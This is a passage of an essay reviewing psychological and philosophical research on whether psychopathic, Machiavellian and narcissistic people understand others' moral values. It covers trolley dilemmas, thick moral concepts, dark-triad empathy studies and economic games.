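Most people already know the rule against hitting, so they can answer questions about it by rote. Sacrificial dilemmas are harder to answer this way, because two familiar rules conflict. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, you can save them by flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards one person; in the other, by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but most people find flipping the switch more acceptable. Many psychologists attribute the difference to an emotional aversion to harming someone with one's own hands. If they are right, people with blunted emotions should object less to the push than others do.

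Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser tested this in 2010 with 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic men, so they seem to have been emotionally flat. The men answered 21 dilemmas, 14 of which involved harming someone directly. All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance than directly, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

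This is stronger than the evidence supports. With only 14 psychopathic men, Cima and colleagues could have detected only a large difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas where direct harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic men were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to cause it. The researchers also asked the men what they would do, which may differ from what they think is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) separated the two questions and found that people with high levels of psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged to be right. The participants were 102 French students, and few of them can have been clinical psychopaths.

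*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled research on dilemmas and on moral reasoning. Across 27 samples with 4,376 people, the overall correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement was .14 (95% confidence interval .06 to .22), about as small as the mind-reading deficit. Even .14 may be too high, since the correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

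Although the average correlation is small, correlations in individual samples ranged from −.41 to .67. *Rational, emotional, or both?* suggests this may be because different components of psychopathy influence decisions about dilemmas in opposite directions, so two groups with the same total scores could give quite different answers. Marshall and colleagues found little sign of this in their own data, but few of the studies they pooled had reported the components separately.

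For dilemmas alone, the correlation was .16, meaning that more psychopathic people were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Marshall and colleagues rightly count this as atypical, but it isn't clearly a mistake, since many philosophers think that sacrificing one person to save five is the right choice. A psychopathic person's answer doesn't show whether he chose it for that reason or because he doesn't much mind harming people.

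*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathic people differ both in their personal standards and in their understanding of what society accepts. If they knew society's standards perfectly and merely rejected them, their answers should have been unusual only when they spoke for themselves.

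The evidence on verdicts supports level 1 fairly well. Most psychopathic people can predict what others will condemn in familiar cases, and often in unfamiliar ones. This also gives them some of level 2, since a person who knows what others condemn knows what to hide from them and what to accuse them of.

### Giving the right reason

A person can give the correct verdict without knowing what the rule is for. Psychologists have mostly studied people's reasons with tests based on the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who believed that moral reasoning develops in stages. At the lowest stages, people think about punishment and their own interests, later about other people's expectations and the law, and at the highest about general principles such as human rights. In his most famous story, a man called Heinz could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Researchers score the participant's reasons rather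 than the answer, so a person who says he should steal it because life matters more than property scores as high as one who says he shouldn't because everybody depends on the law.

In the most common version of the test, participants rank reasons that the researchers have written. Marshall and colleagues found that more psychopathic people gave less weight to general principles (a correlation of −.22 across five samples) and slightly more to personal interest (.11 across two). Across all the tests of moral reasoning, the correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was only .10 and not statistically significant. In a small unpublished study of violent offenders, the men with the greatest emotional deficits appealed to advanced moral reasons more often. The study had only 29 participants and proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that callous people can't produce a principled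 argument.

A ranking also shows which reasons a person finds important, or wants to seem to find important, but not which reasons he knows about. The same goes for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how much considerations such as harm, fairness and loyalty matter to their moral judgements. In a second analysis of 4,294 people, Marshall and colleagues found that those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (−.26), fairness (−.17), purity and respect for authority. They compare these differences to differences in taste. A man who gives little weight to fairness can still know that cheating will infuriate other people, just as a man who dislikes sweet food can know that his guests love it.

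Blair's evidence is more direct, because he asked the men to explain their judgments in their own words, and they rarely mentioned the victim. But they may have left out the victim's pain because it didn't interest them. They could presumably have told him why other people object to hitting if he had asked.

Knowing the right reason is part of level 3 because it means knowing what people value for its own sake. Someone who knows that people condemn fraud because it betrays trust can predict that they will also object to a betrayal that breaks no law. The tests suggest that psychopathic people have most of this knowledge for values that nearly everybody shares, though they may seldom think of it unprompted. None of the tests measures how well a person knows the way somebody else ranks their values.

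### The victim's experience

In many stories about wrongdoing, people can reach the usual verdict without thinking about the victim. If a man tries to poison his neighbour, his intention is enough to condemn him. *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) therefore looks at cases where the intention is innocent and only the outcome is bad. In one story, Grace is touring a chemical plant with a friend and puts white powder from a container marked "sugar" in the friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies.

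The researchers gave 48 such stories to 20 prisoners who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R and 25 who scored 20 or less. The men rated each act from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable). For accidents like Grace's, the psychopathic men averaged 4.63 and the others 3.84, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The two groups' averages were almost identical for deliberate harm (1.37 and 1.40) and for failed attempts to harm, as when Grace believes that the powder is poison but it is actually sugar.

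Young and colleagues suggest that most people blame Grace a little because the friend's death upsets them, and that it upsets psychopaths less. This would explain why earlier researchers, who mostly asked about deliberate harm, found so little difference between psychopaths and other people. But the difference in this study was only just significant, and when the researchers included 19 men with intermediate scores, the correlation between psychopathy and leniency was .22 and not significant. The psychopathic men may also have concentrated on Grace's intention and ignored information that conflicted with it, a habit that other studies have found in psychopathic offenders.

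Their answer is arguably also the better one, since Grace had no way of knowing. Young and colleagues note that ordinary people who think harder about an innocent person's intentions also tend to be more forgiving. People may therefore be lenient towards Grace because they think more about her or because they think less about her friend. Neither would show that the psychopathic men failed to realise that the friend wanted to live. They might still underestimate how angry the friend's parents would be with Grace if they judged by their own mild reaction, but the experiment did not ask them to predict other people's reactions.

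Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, came closer to separating knowledge of a victim's feelings from the weight people give them. They argue that everybody has learned the rule against injuring people, so questions about injury are easy to answer without empathy. The rule less clearly covers frightening someone without touching him. In one of their scenarios, you are sitting in a park when a stranger points at you and laughs, and you throw a large rock at him as hard as you can. In the four versions, he either sees the rock coming or doesn't, and it either knocks him out or misses by an inch because you aimed it to miss. So in one version he is terrified but unhurt, and in another he walks on without noticing anything.

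The 39 participants, mostly students or other young adults, rated how acceptable each act was. The researchers then divided them at the middle score on a psychopathy questionnaire. Both halves thought it worse to hit the stranger than to miss him unnoticed. The lower-scoring half also thought it worse to frighten him than to miss him unnoticed, but the higher-scoring half's ratings of those two acts didn't differ significantly. People with high psychopathy scores gave much the same ratings as everyone else of how frightened the victim would be. They apparently knew how frightened he would be but didn't count it against the person who threw the rock.

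A second group of 51 gave similar results, although the difference between the halves narrowly missed significance. These are weak studies of psychopathy. About three quarters of the participants were women, "high" meant only the upper half of a university community, and after the researchers adjusted for high scorers' general leniency, the effect appeared only when they split the sample in two. The scenarios also made the victim's fear obvious (he flinched and cried out), so they can't show whether high scorers would notice subtler fear.

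If the finding holds up, it has two possible explanations. High scorers may know exactly how bad it is to be terrified and not care, or they may know that the man is frightened without knowing how bad that is for him. An earlier experiment by Cardinale and Marsh gives some support to the second explanation. Among 40 people, those with more psychopathic traits found it more acceptable to make remarks like "You better watch your back". They were also less likely to expect that such a remark would frighten them, which statistically accounted for part of their tolerance. Cardinale and Marsh also quote a sex offender who knew that his victims were frightened but said he didn't really understand it, because he had been frightened himself and it wasn't unpleasant.

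That man could label his victims' emotion correctly and could no doubt use it to control them. But if he meant what he said, he was wrong about what fear was like for them. He would fall short at level 3, because he didn't know how strongly they wanted to escape it, and at level 4, because he couldn't see why. He could still learn from experience that people will do a lot to avoid fear, much as a colour-blind driver learns which traffic light means stop.

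In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong describes an experiment in which he and his collaborators tested whether words such as "murder" automatically push prisoners towards a negative response, within less than a second and before they can choose a suitable answer. The words had this effect on prisoners low in psychopathy but much less, if at all, on those high in it. Unpleasant words with no moral content affected both groups. Sinnott-Armstrong, who also co-wrote the 2012 forced-choice study, infers that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them. The experiment suggests that something is missing from their own attitudes, but reaction times can't settle the philosophical question of whether a person without that reaction can still fully understand why others condemn murder.

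### Society's morality and Ruth's values

Nearly all these tests deal with rules that a whole society shares. Such rules are unusually easy to learn because parents and teachers repeat them, courts enforce them, and films show what happens to people who break them. Psychopaths have had the same lessons as everyone else, so it would be surprising if they didn't know that people object to theft.

Knowing what most people consider wrong isn't enough to know what Ruth values. Her neighbour might agree with her about every item on Aharoni's list and about both trolley cases, and still be delighted if an employer made her own grandson the ten-year offer that Ruth would hate. The two women share a morality but want different things from life, so someone could know that morality perfectly and still be unable to say which of them would turn the employer down. Conversely, a man who grew up among criminals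 may have a strange idea of what most people condemn but know precisely what his mother would never forgive.

Shared morality helps the con man at the start. Before he has learned anything about Ruth, he can assume, probably correctly, that she disapproves of fraud and feels some duty towards her family. But he can't infer from this her particular fear of dependence, or how she would rank it against losing money. If he also tends to think that being frightened isn't so bad, he may talk about nursing homes for too long and be puzzled when she stops answering and rings her daughter.

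## Can someone understand a value without caring about it?

Suppose the con man could explain why Ruth dreads depending on other people, yet felt nothing about it. Some philosophers would say he understood her well and was simply a bad man. Others would say he had only learned to talk like someone who understands. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether someone can understand moral right and wrong without caring about them, and their usual example is the psychopath.

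### Moral words in inverted commas

Cleckley noticed that his patients could talk about love, shame and remorse as well as anybody, and concluded that the words meant almost nothing to them. He compared psychopathy to a speech disorder in which brain damage leaves a patient able to produce well-formed sentences with no real meaning behind them. But unlike such a patient, a psychopath can use speech to communicate. His apology may persuade someone to lend him money again, so he must at least know what it will mean to that person.

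An idea from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare (not the psychologist behind the PCL-R) describes this skill better. Hare held that a person who sincerely says "I ought to repay her" is telling himself to do it. But people can also use "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean only that others require the act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he applied the idea to "rude" as well, since a speaker can call a remark rude with a certain tone of voice and not condemn it.

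These judgements have content. "Ruth would call that 'dishonest'" is true or false, and the con man has to know something about Ruth to get it right. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that psychopaths' moral talk is of this kind, and that they use it to manipulate people or to fit in. If so, Cleckley was wrong to think that the words mean almost nothing to them. A psychopath who says "wrong" may mean what other people condemn, and may know very well what that is.

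### Judging an act wrong and not minding

Philosophers use the name "amoralist" for someone who judges acts to be wrong but isn't at all moved to avoid them. Imagine a man who finds a wallet, agrees that it would be wrong to keep it, and keeps it anyway. He feels no reluctance, so he isn't giving in to temptation. David Brink, an externalist, thinks such a man is possible. On his view, judging an act wrong doesn't by itself move anyone to avoid it. Most people are moved because they also have some sympathy or wish to do right, which this man lacks.

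Michael Smith, an internalist, denies that the man has made a real moral judgement. Smith holds that anyone who judges an act wrong will have some motivation to avoid it, unless something such as severe depression interferes with her practical reasoning. On his view, a clear-headed man who has no such motivation is only trying to make a moral judgement. Smith compares him to a woman, blind from birth, who has a machine that lets her feel the colours of things through her skin. She calls tomatoes red as reliably as anyone, but people can still dispute whether she has fully mastered the word "red". So the amoralist's reliable use of "wrong" doesn't prove that he has mastered that word either.

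Whoever is right, the blind woman could tell a greengrocer which tomatoes his customers won't buy. Similarly, even if Smith is entirely right about moral judgement, the con man could still know everything that Ruth condemns.

Levy doubts that psychopaths believe the moral rules they know about, and his doubt doesn't depend on Smith's link between judgement and motivation. He predicts that psychopaths with nothing to gain from looking good would deny that certain rules bind them. Researchers could test this by asking them, but because psychopaths habitually lie, researchers would first have to convince them that nothing depended on their answers.

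### What do psychopaths lack?

Philosophers who think psychopaths fail to understand morality disagree about why. *Psychopathy*, a 2018 special issue of the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy, contrasts two main explanations. Shaun Nichols and Jesse Prinz trace ordinary moral judgement to emotion, much as Blair's theory does.

Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom argue that moral understanding depends mainly on the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and that psychopaths are bad at this even when only their own interests are at stake. Levy cites a prisoner who intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, but had no qualifications for any of these jobs. A man who can't take his own goals seriously enough to pursue them might well fail to see why other people's goals should limit what he does.

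John Deigh objects that selfishness isn't illogical. *Moral responsibility in psychopathy* (Ramplin and Ayob, 2017) explains his argument that a selfish man can consistently believe that others ought to leave him alone and that he may interfere with them, as long as he doesn't see their situation as relevantly like his own. Deigh thinks that seeing the likeness takes empathy. Someone in the reason camp could answer that a man who misses such an obvious likeness is reasoning badly.

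Studying psychopaths can't settle whether moral understanding depends on emotion or on practical reasoning, because they tend to have weak emotions and reason poorly about what to do. Luca Malatesti argued in 2009 that the evidence left the dispute open, but that psychopaths would have some defect of moral understanding on either theory. To tell which theory is right, researchers would need to study people who have only one of these problems.

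Antony Duff describes the psychopath's defect as blindness to moral reasons. A colour-blind person can't fully take part in conversations about colour, and Duff thinks psychopaths are similarly cut off from moral life. Someone with this blindness could still know what matters to other people. Ramplin and Ayob's invented psychopath, John, quarrels with his brother, then takes the collar off his brother's dog and lets it out. He would have no reason to remove the collar unless he knew that his brother would want the dog back and would suffer more if nobody could return it. John is relying on that suffering, so if he is blind to something, it is that the suffering counts against letting the dog out.

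Levy thinks the gap may go deeper. He argues that harming a person interrupts the plans and projects through which she shapes her life, and that understanding this requires some ability to imagine one's own future and revisit one's own past. He presents evidence that many psychopaths are poor at both. He also quotes a man who conned and robbed vulnerable elderly women and decided that they "got their money's worth" from his attentions. Levy thinks this man did not grasp that his victims had lives with a direction of their own. If the con man in Ruth's case has the same problem, he may know that her savings are for Daniel but not see how much of her life she has organised around never having to ask anyone for money. He would then be missing part of levels 3 and 4.

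But a man who understood all this perfectly and wanted an excuse might say the same thing about getting their money's worth. Levy also accepts that the problem may be limited to less successful psychopaths, since others seem able to carry out long-term plans. Sending a widow patient messages for a month requires a plan, so his argument is weakest for the manipulators who are best at long frauds.

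According to the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy, later failures to replicate Blair's experiment with the schoolroom rules led some researchers to stop asking whether psychopaths can grasp morality and to study which values they hold. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a contributor to the same issue of the journal, suspects instead that the usual checklists misclassify too many people as psychopaths, and proposes stricter criteria based on defects in moral psychology. These criteria could make research samples cleaner, but they could also make the answer circular, because researchers who exclude everyone with normal moral understanding will find that psychopaths lack it.

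### Does a lack of feeling cause a lack of knowledge?

David Shoemaker has tried to explain how an emotional defect could make someone blind to moral reasons. According to *The Selves and the Shoemaker* (Finlay, 2011), he holds that psychopaths can identify other people's emotions in a detached way but can't share them. On this view, that makes them insensitive to some moral reasons, so they are not responsible, at least in some ways, for ignoring those reasons.

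Finlay objects that "insensitive" could mean either that psychopaths don't notice the reasons or that they notice them and aren't moved. Suppose a man makes a joke that humiliates a colleague. If he understands emotions normally, he knows that she feels humiliated, which is what makes the joke wrong. His failure to share her humiliation can't explain how he could miss that. It does explain why he doesn't care, but not caring is a poor excuse if he knew. Not caring also doesn't explain why Blair's psychopaths gave odd answers and seldom mentioned the victim.

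Shoemaker might reply that being moved by a reason is part of recognising it, so people who weren't moved by a victim's pain would leave it out when explaining why an act is wrong. Finlay thinks this reply works only if psychopaths are giving their own views. He doubts that they are, because they say an act is wrong for breaking the rules but ignore the rules themselves. He thinks they are more likely trying to say what ordinary people would say. If they understood emotions as well as ordinary people do, they should get this right. Finlay concludes that psychopaths probably have trouble both understanding and feeling emotions.

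The reasoning is good, but it depends on the answers being odd, a claim of Shoemaker's that Finlay accepts for the sake of argument. The later forced-choice study found no such oddity overall, which is what Finlay's argument would predict for people who understand others' emotions normally but don't care about them. The small average deficit in mind-reading is therefore better evidence for his conclusion than the moral judgements are.

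Individual psychopaths may also differ from the average. Shoemaker cites Sam Vaknin, the subject of the documentary *I, Psychopath*, who reportedly gives clinical analyses of other people's feelings. Finlay accepts that an intelligent, observant and curious psychopath might become an expert on emotion by indirect means.

Shoemaker told Finlay that he was thinking of something like the position of people born blind, who know that the sky is blue but not what blue looks like. Finlay replied that this would be a real gap in understanding. He pointed out that one can know exactly what an emotion is like for someone without sharing it at that moment. A woman who once panicked in a lift knows what her neighbour is going through when the lift sticks, even if she dislikes him and is enjoying the delay. Someone who has never panicked may know only that the neighbour is sweating and wants to get out.

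### Knowing and appreciating in law

Courts face a similar distinction. In many jurisdictions, according to Sinnott-Armstrong, defendants aren't criminally responsible if a mental disorder leaves them unable to appreciate that their conduct was wrong, and appreciating this means more than knowing it. Someone may know that murder is illegal and that everyone condemns it, and still not appreciate its wrongness in this sense. Statutes and judges have left the meaning of "appreciate" vague.

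Sinnott-Armstrong proposes to make it precise by using the automatic response to words such as "murder", which highly psychopathic prisoners mostly lacked in his experiment. He thinks courts should find people without this response not guilty by reason of insanity, or on some similar ground, and hold them in secure treatment facilities. Ramplin and Ayob report that in English courts, by contrast, a psychopathic defendant charged with murder is likely to succeed only with a defence of diminished responsibility, which leads to a conviction for manslaughter and implies that he was partly responsible.

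Someone can lack an automatic reaction and still understand what others feel, as when a surgeon stops flinching at blood but still knows that it frightens her patients. Such a reaction may still be a reasonable thing to look for when deciding whom to punish.

### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell's 1981 argument about outsiders is more useful for predictions, because it implies that certain people will make mistakes. It concerns words such as "cruel", "loyal" and "courageous", which philosophers call thick because they both describe and evaluate. "Wrong" is a thin word, because calling an act wrong condemns it but barely describes it.

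Hare and others believed that you could divide a thick word, such as "cruel", into a neutral description and an added attitude. McDowell argues that if they were right, an outsider could learn the description, ignore the attitude and still apply the word correctly to new cases. He thinks nobody could do this. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes an example from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't being cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts have in common without using "cruel" or a similar word.

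*From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) quotes a passage in which McDowell sees no difficulty in predicting what a community will admire without sharing the admiration. He thinks an outsider will fail if they haven't even tried to make sense of it. This is a narrower claim than saying that nobody can apply a community's moral words without sharing its values.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams describes a sympathetic observer who understands people's values without holding them. The observer can follow how they use a word, anticipate what they will say and join in their discussions. He must grasp in imagination why the word matters to them, though he may never use it in his own voice. He will talk about "what they call" loyal, and Williams takes his intelligent use of that phrase as evidence that he understands them. This is close to Hare's inverted-commas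 use of value words, but Hare thought a purely neutral equivalent was possible in principle, while Williams doubts that one will always be available.

So far, neither philosopher's view rules out the con man understanding Ruth's independence. He doesn't admire it, but he has a strong motive to make sense of it, and "sympathetic" in Williams's sense doesn't mean kind. However, we naturally picture the observer as an anthropologist who has friends and loyalties at home and can use them to imagine the loyalties of others. A con man who has never been loyal to anyone lacks that experience, which might make it harder for him to understand what other people value.

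### Predicting disloyalty without feeling loyal

Ines, an invented accountant, has never felt loyalty to anybody. She moves to a fishing town and wants to predict which acts people there will call disloyal. In her first year she hears the word used of a deckhand who joined a rival boat in mid-season, a skipper who undercut his neighbours after they had agreed a price, and a man who told an insurer that his brother's claim was false. She concludes that an act is disloyal if it costs your relatives or workmates money. The rule fits all three cases, but it does badly the following year:

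| New case | Ines's rule | The town's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A deckhand leaves her boat short-handed to nurse her dying sister | Disloyal | Not disloyal |
| A skipper reports his brother for sailing with a faulty life raft, and the brother loses his licence | Disloyal | Not disloyal |
| A deckhand laughs along when visitors mock his drowned skipper | Not disloyal | Disloyal |
| A man sells recordings of his crew's radio chatter to a television company | Not disloyal | Disloyal |

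She could add exceptions for illness and safety, and a clause about insulting the dead, but she would need another clause for the next unexpected case. McDowell would expect this of someone who treats the word as a label for a strange collection of acts.

Then she asks what the word is for. At sea, people have to rely on each other where nobody can enforce a promise, so they want to know who will stand by them when it requires a sacrifice. Ines now thinks an act is disloyal if it lets down people who are entitled to rely on you, for the sake of something less important. She can explain all four verdicts this way, including the one about the radio recordings, a case nobody in the town had considered before. The crew spoke freely because they trusted everyone who was listening.

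Elstein and Hurka would point out that her new definition contains value judgements. She has to know who the town thinks is entitled to rely on whom, and that it ranks a dying sister above a season's catch and a crew's lives above a skipper's licence. They analyse many virtues this way. Courage, roughly, is accepting a danger for something worth more than the harm one risks. The Spartans were brave to stand at Thermopylae, but resisting an armed robber to save a nickel would be foolhardy. So to predict what a community will call courageous, one must know what it thinks is worth risking harm for.

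Elstein and Hurka accept McDowell's point that nobody can apply such words correctly without making some evaluations. They deny that this rules out analysing thick words, because the evaluations inside them may need only simple ideas such as "good" and "better". Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, also thinks the argument assumes too much about what McDowell's opponents must believe. Ines can use the analysis to work out what she needs to find out. The town's rankings are facts about the town, and she can learn them without agreeing with them. She may privately think skippers should pay people properly and stop talking about loyalty.

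If she can do all this, she has reached level 4 for one of the town's values without caring about it. She can also learn where the townspeople will disagree. Suppose an energy company offers skippers good money to guard a wind farm that will close part of the fishing ground. She should predict a quarrel, because some people will call it disloyal to accept and others will say the skippers have families to feed.

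A person who has never felt loyal may still have been let down and been furious about it, which gives her some relevant experience to draw on. Ramplin and Ayob cite Jonathan Glover's interviews with psychopathic patients in a high-security hospital, some of whom had a morality that emphasised fairness and rights but wasn't based on empathy. These patients might understand disloyalty fairly well from having been treated disloyally.

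But Ines could still misjudge how much a betrayal matters and what would make up for it. If she thinks of disloyalty as an inconvenience, she may expect the deckhand who laughed at his drowned skipper to put things right by giving the widow money. The town would probably think the offer made things worse. Ines could learn this from a single incident, and would then need to work out whether it also applies to the man who sold the recordings.

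### Two meanings of "understand"

Some of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed about what Ines could predict. If understanding loyalty includes being moved by it, she doesn't understand it, even with a perfect score. People do use "understand" this way when they say "you don't understand" to a friend who has never lost a parent, even if he has said all the right things. Smith's view that real moral judgements bring motivation with them and Sinnott-Armstrong's account of appreciation are similar. They may be right about judgement or criminal responsibility, but nothing follows about how often an uncaring person will mispredict what others do.

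The testable claim is that people who don't feel a value will predict well in familiar cases and badly in new ones. Researchers could have participants study a community's verdicts, then predict its verdicts on new cases chosen so that simple rules would fail. Since members of a community disagree, the fair standard would be how well one member predicts the others.

The design should account for Väyrynen's argument that many words with no moral content are just as hard to apply from a list of examples. "Painful" is one, and even "horse" and "red" are hard to define in other terms. If Ines failed with "disloyal", she might have seen too few examples of an untidy concept. She should therefore also predict something morally neutral but equally untidy, such as which boats the locals will say handle well. A lack of loyalty would plausibly explain her failure only if she did worse than other newcomers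 with "disloyal" but about as well as they did with the boats.

He also distinguishes applying a word correctly from predicting how people will apply it. The townspeople may be wrong about the man who informed on his brother's false insurance claim. A moral philosopher would want to know whether they are, while a manipulator needs to know what they will say, even when they are mistaken.

The con man has a harder task than Ines in one respect. People in a town argue about their values in public, so she can listen and see who wins. Ruth may never have explained to anyone, even herself, why she hates being in someone's debt, so he would have to work it out from a few stories and from what she refuses.

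## Are Machiavellian and narcissistic people better at reading others?

If insight into people makes manipulation more successful, those most inclined to manipulate should read others better than the rest of us do. They might have taken up manipulation because they read people well, or learned to read people by manipulating them. Psychologists have looked for this advantage in the general population by comparing people with stronger and weaker dark-triad traits.

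The advantage in reading others should be clearest in Machiavellians, since calculated manipulation defines them. Narcissists have a motive too, because they want admiration and knowing what impresses people helps them get it.

### What people say about their own empathy

Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants, none of them patients. The participants filled in questionnaires about their personality and their empathy. These are the correlations between each trait and self-rated empathy:

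| Trait | Cognitive empathy (95% confidence interval) | Affective empathy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | .061 (−.036 to .159) | −.134 (−.195 to −.073) |
| Machiavellianism | −.089 (−.145 to −.032) | −.291 (−.324 to −.257) |
| Psychopathy | −.229 (−.352 to −.106) | −.347 (−.429 to −.265) |

Machiavellians don't claim to have unusual insight into others. If we randomly paired people who score high on Machiavellianism with people who score low, the high scorer would report less cognitive empathy in about 55% of pairs and less affective empathy in about 67%. Narcissists rated their own understanding of others slightly higher than other people rated theirs, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

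The results for narcissism varied widely between studies, perhaps because the trait takes two forms. Grandiose narcissists are openly self-important, while vulnerable ones are defensive and easily hurt. Some psychologists think the grandiose kind are more perceptive. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* (Duradoni, Gursesli and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies and found only one that separated the two. In that study, cognitive empathy had a correlation of −.06 with grandiose narcissism and −.17 with vulnerable narcissism, so grandiose narcissists did better than vulnerable ones but showed no advantage over other people.

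The traits also overlap, so it is hard to tell which one accounts for a low score. Heym, Firth and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy at the Heart of Darkness*, gave questionnaires to 301 people, most of them women. According to Duradoni's summary, all three traits were associated with lower cognitive empathy, but only psychopathy remained so after the researchers controlled for the overlap. Machiavellians may therefore rate themselves low mainly because many of them are also somewhat psychopathic.

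A bigger problem is that people are bad at judging their own insight. Shukla and Upadhyay cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Murphy and Lilienfeld, which found that self-rated cognitive empathy had almost no relationship with test performance. The ratings seem to reflect how much people want to understand others. Narcissists have an obvious reason to overrate themselves, and Duradoni and colleagues report that narcissists score in the normal range on tests.

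Psychopathic people may instead underrate how well they understand others. Their self-ratings imply a larger deficit (−.229) than Song and colleagues found on tests in the general population (−.170). Some may say they don't understand others when they mean they don't bother to. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may not be real.

### Machiavellians on mind-reading tests

Paal and Bereczkei (2007), in *Adult theory of mind, cooperation, Machiavellianism*, found no significant correlation between Machiavellianism and theory of mind. People in their study who were better at reading others tended to be more cooperative. Lyons and colleagues (2010) found that Machiavellians were worse than others at working out both thoughts and feelings. Ali and Chamorro-Premuzic (2010), in *Investigating Theory of Mind deficits in nonclinical psychopathy and Machiavellianism*, found that Machiavellians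 were also worse at recognising emotions from faces, eyes and voices. Some researchers have found the reverse in children, but the adult results don't support the idea that manipulators are especially good at reading others.

This puzzled researchers who believed that Machiavellians exploit others successfully. *Machiavellianism and Spontaneous Mentalization* looks for the explanation in motivation instead of skill. People differ in how often they wonder, unprompted, what somebody is thinking or planning. If Machiavellians do this a lot, they are the opposite of psychopathic prisoners, who some psychologists think can take another person's view but seldom do so unless asked. Someone who is mediocre at reading people but often wonders what they are worried about may learn more than a talented reader who never does.

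Skill may still make a difference among those who want to manipulate. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* measured how well people in Germany and China recognized emotions, using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. Among the German women, the more Machiavellian ones made more use of emotionally manipulative tactics, but only if their test scores were average or good. This fits the idea that understanding emotions gives manipulators more ways to manipulate. However, the result was only just significant, and it concerns how much people manipulate, not how well they do it.

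Duradoni and colleagues suggest that Machiavellians and psychopaths make up for weak empathy by using methods that don't need it, such as intimidation and seduction. Intimidation is a fair example, since most people fear the same few things, but seduction is an odd one, because someone who ignores the other person's responses is unlikely to succeed.

### Winning money without reading minds

Economic games measure success better than questionnaires do, because players can take home real money. In *Machiavellian Individuals' Reciprocation Tend to Be Smaller in a Trust Game*, Szijjártó, Kocsor and Bereczkei (2018) had 116 Hungarian students play a two-player game. The first player receives 1,000 forints (about $4) and decides how much to give to the second. The computer doubles that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Each student played once in each role.

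Students who scored high for Machiavellianism handed over about as much as low scorers when they played first. As second players, they returned less (427 forints on average, against 514) and finished with about 6% more money. They didn't have to understand anyone to do this, because their partner was anonymous (and secretly the experimenter) and they would have made the most money by returning nothing.

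A public goods game gives players more to observe. *Döntések társas dilemmahelyzetekben* (Czibor, 2014), a Hungarian doctoral thesis on social dilemmas, describes games with 150 students in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received some money and chose how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter doubled the pot and divided it equally among all five. Players could see one another's payments but knew each other only by code.

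Suppose that five players have 100 forints each, and four of them pay in 60 while the fifth pays in 20. The pot of 260 doubles to 520, so everyone gets 104 back. The first four players end the round with 144 each and the fifth with 184. He is ahead by the 40 he underpaid. A player who pays in less than the others always gains the difference over them, because everyone gets the same share of the pot and the players differ only in what they kept.

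The more Machiavellian students paid in less (a correlation of −.29 over the whole game), and the high scorers won more, relative to their group's average, than the low scorers did. Anyone who pays in less than the group's average will win more than that average, even if he has no idea what the others are thinking, so the high scorers' larger winnings are not evidence that they read the others better.

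Earning a lot in total is harder because it depends on what the others do. Many players pay in as long as their partners do, and pay in less when they see someone holding back. Czibor found that free riders, who paid in little or nothing, beat the others in their own groups but earned no more than players in general, because their partners also became less generous. A clever exploiter would shift a little effort from winning each round to keeping the others paying.

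He could do this by tracking only his partners' behaviour. He might start by paying in 40, drop to 30 if their payments hold steady, and go up to 50 if their payments begin to fall. He needs to know only what they paid, not whether they are kind, confused or afraid of looking mean. According to *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact*, research on a public goods game found that Machiavellians earned more by constantly monitoring their opponents and adjusting their own moves. *Data sharing as social dilemma* also cites Bereczkei and Czibor's finding that Machiavellians respond more than others to the situation and to what people around them do.

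Czibor's round-by-round figures fit this picture less well. The link between Machiavellianism and low payments was strongest in the first round (−.33), before anyone had seen what the others would do, and weakest in the last (−.21). A player who planned to exploit people's willingness to match him would instead pay generously at first and cut back later. The difference between rounds may be chance, but these students seem to have profited at least partly by being stingy from the start.

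Czibor, Vincze and Bereczkei (2014), in *Feelings and motives underlying Machiavellian behavioural strategies*, report that high scorers also used fewer verbs about emotions and fewer "we" forms when they explained their decisions after the game. This suggests that they thought less about the group, though people may also leave feelings out of an explanation because they consider them irrelevant.

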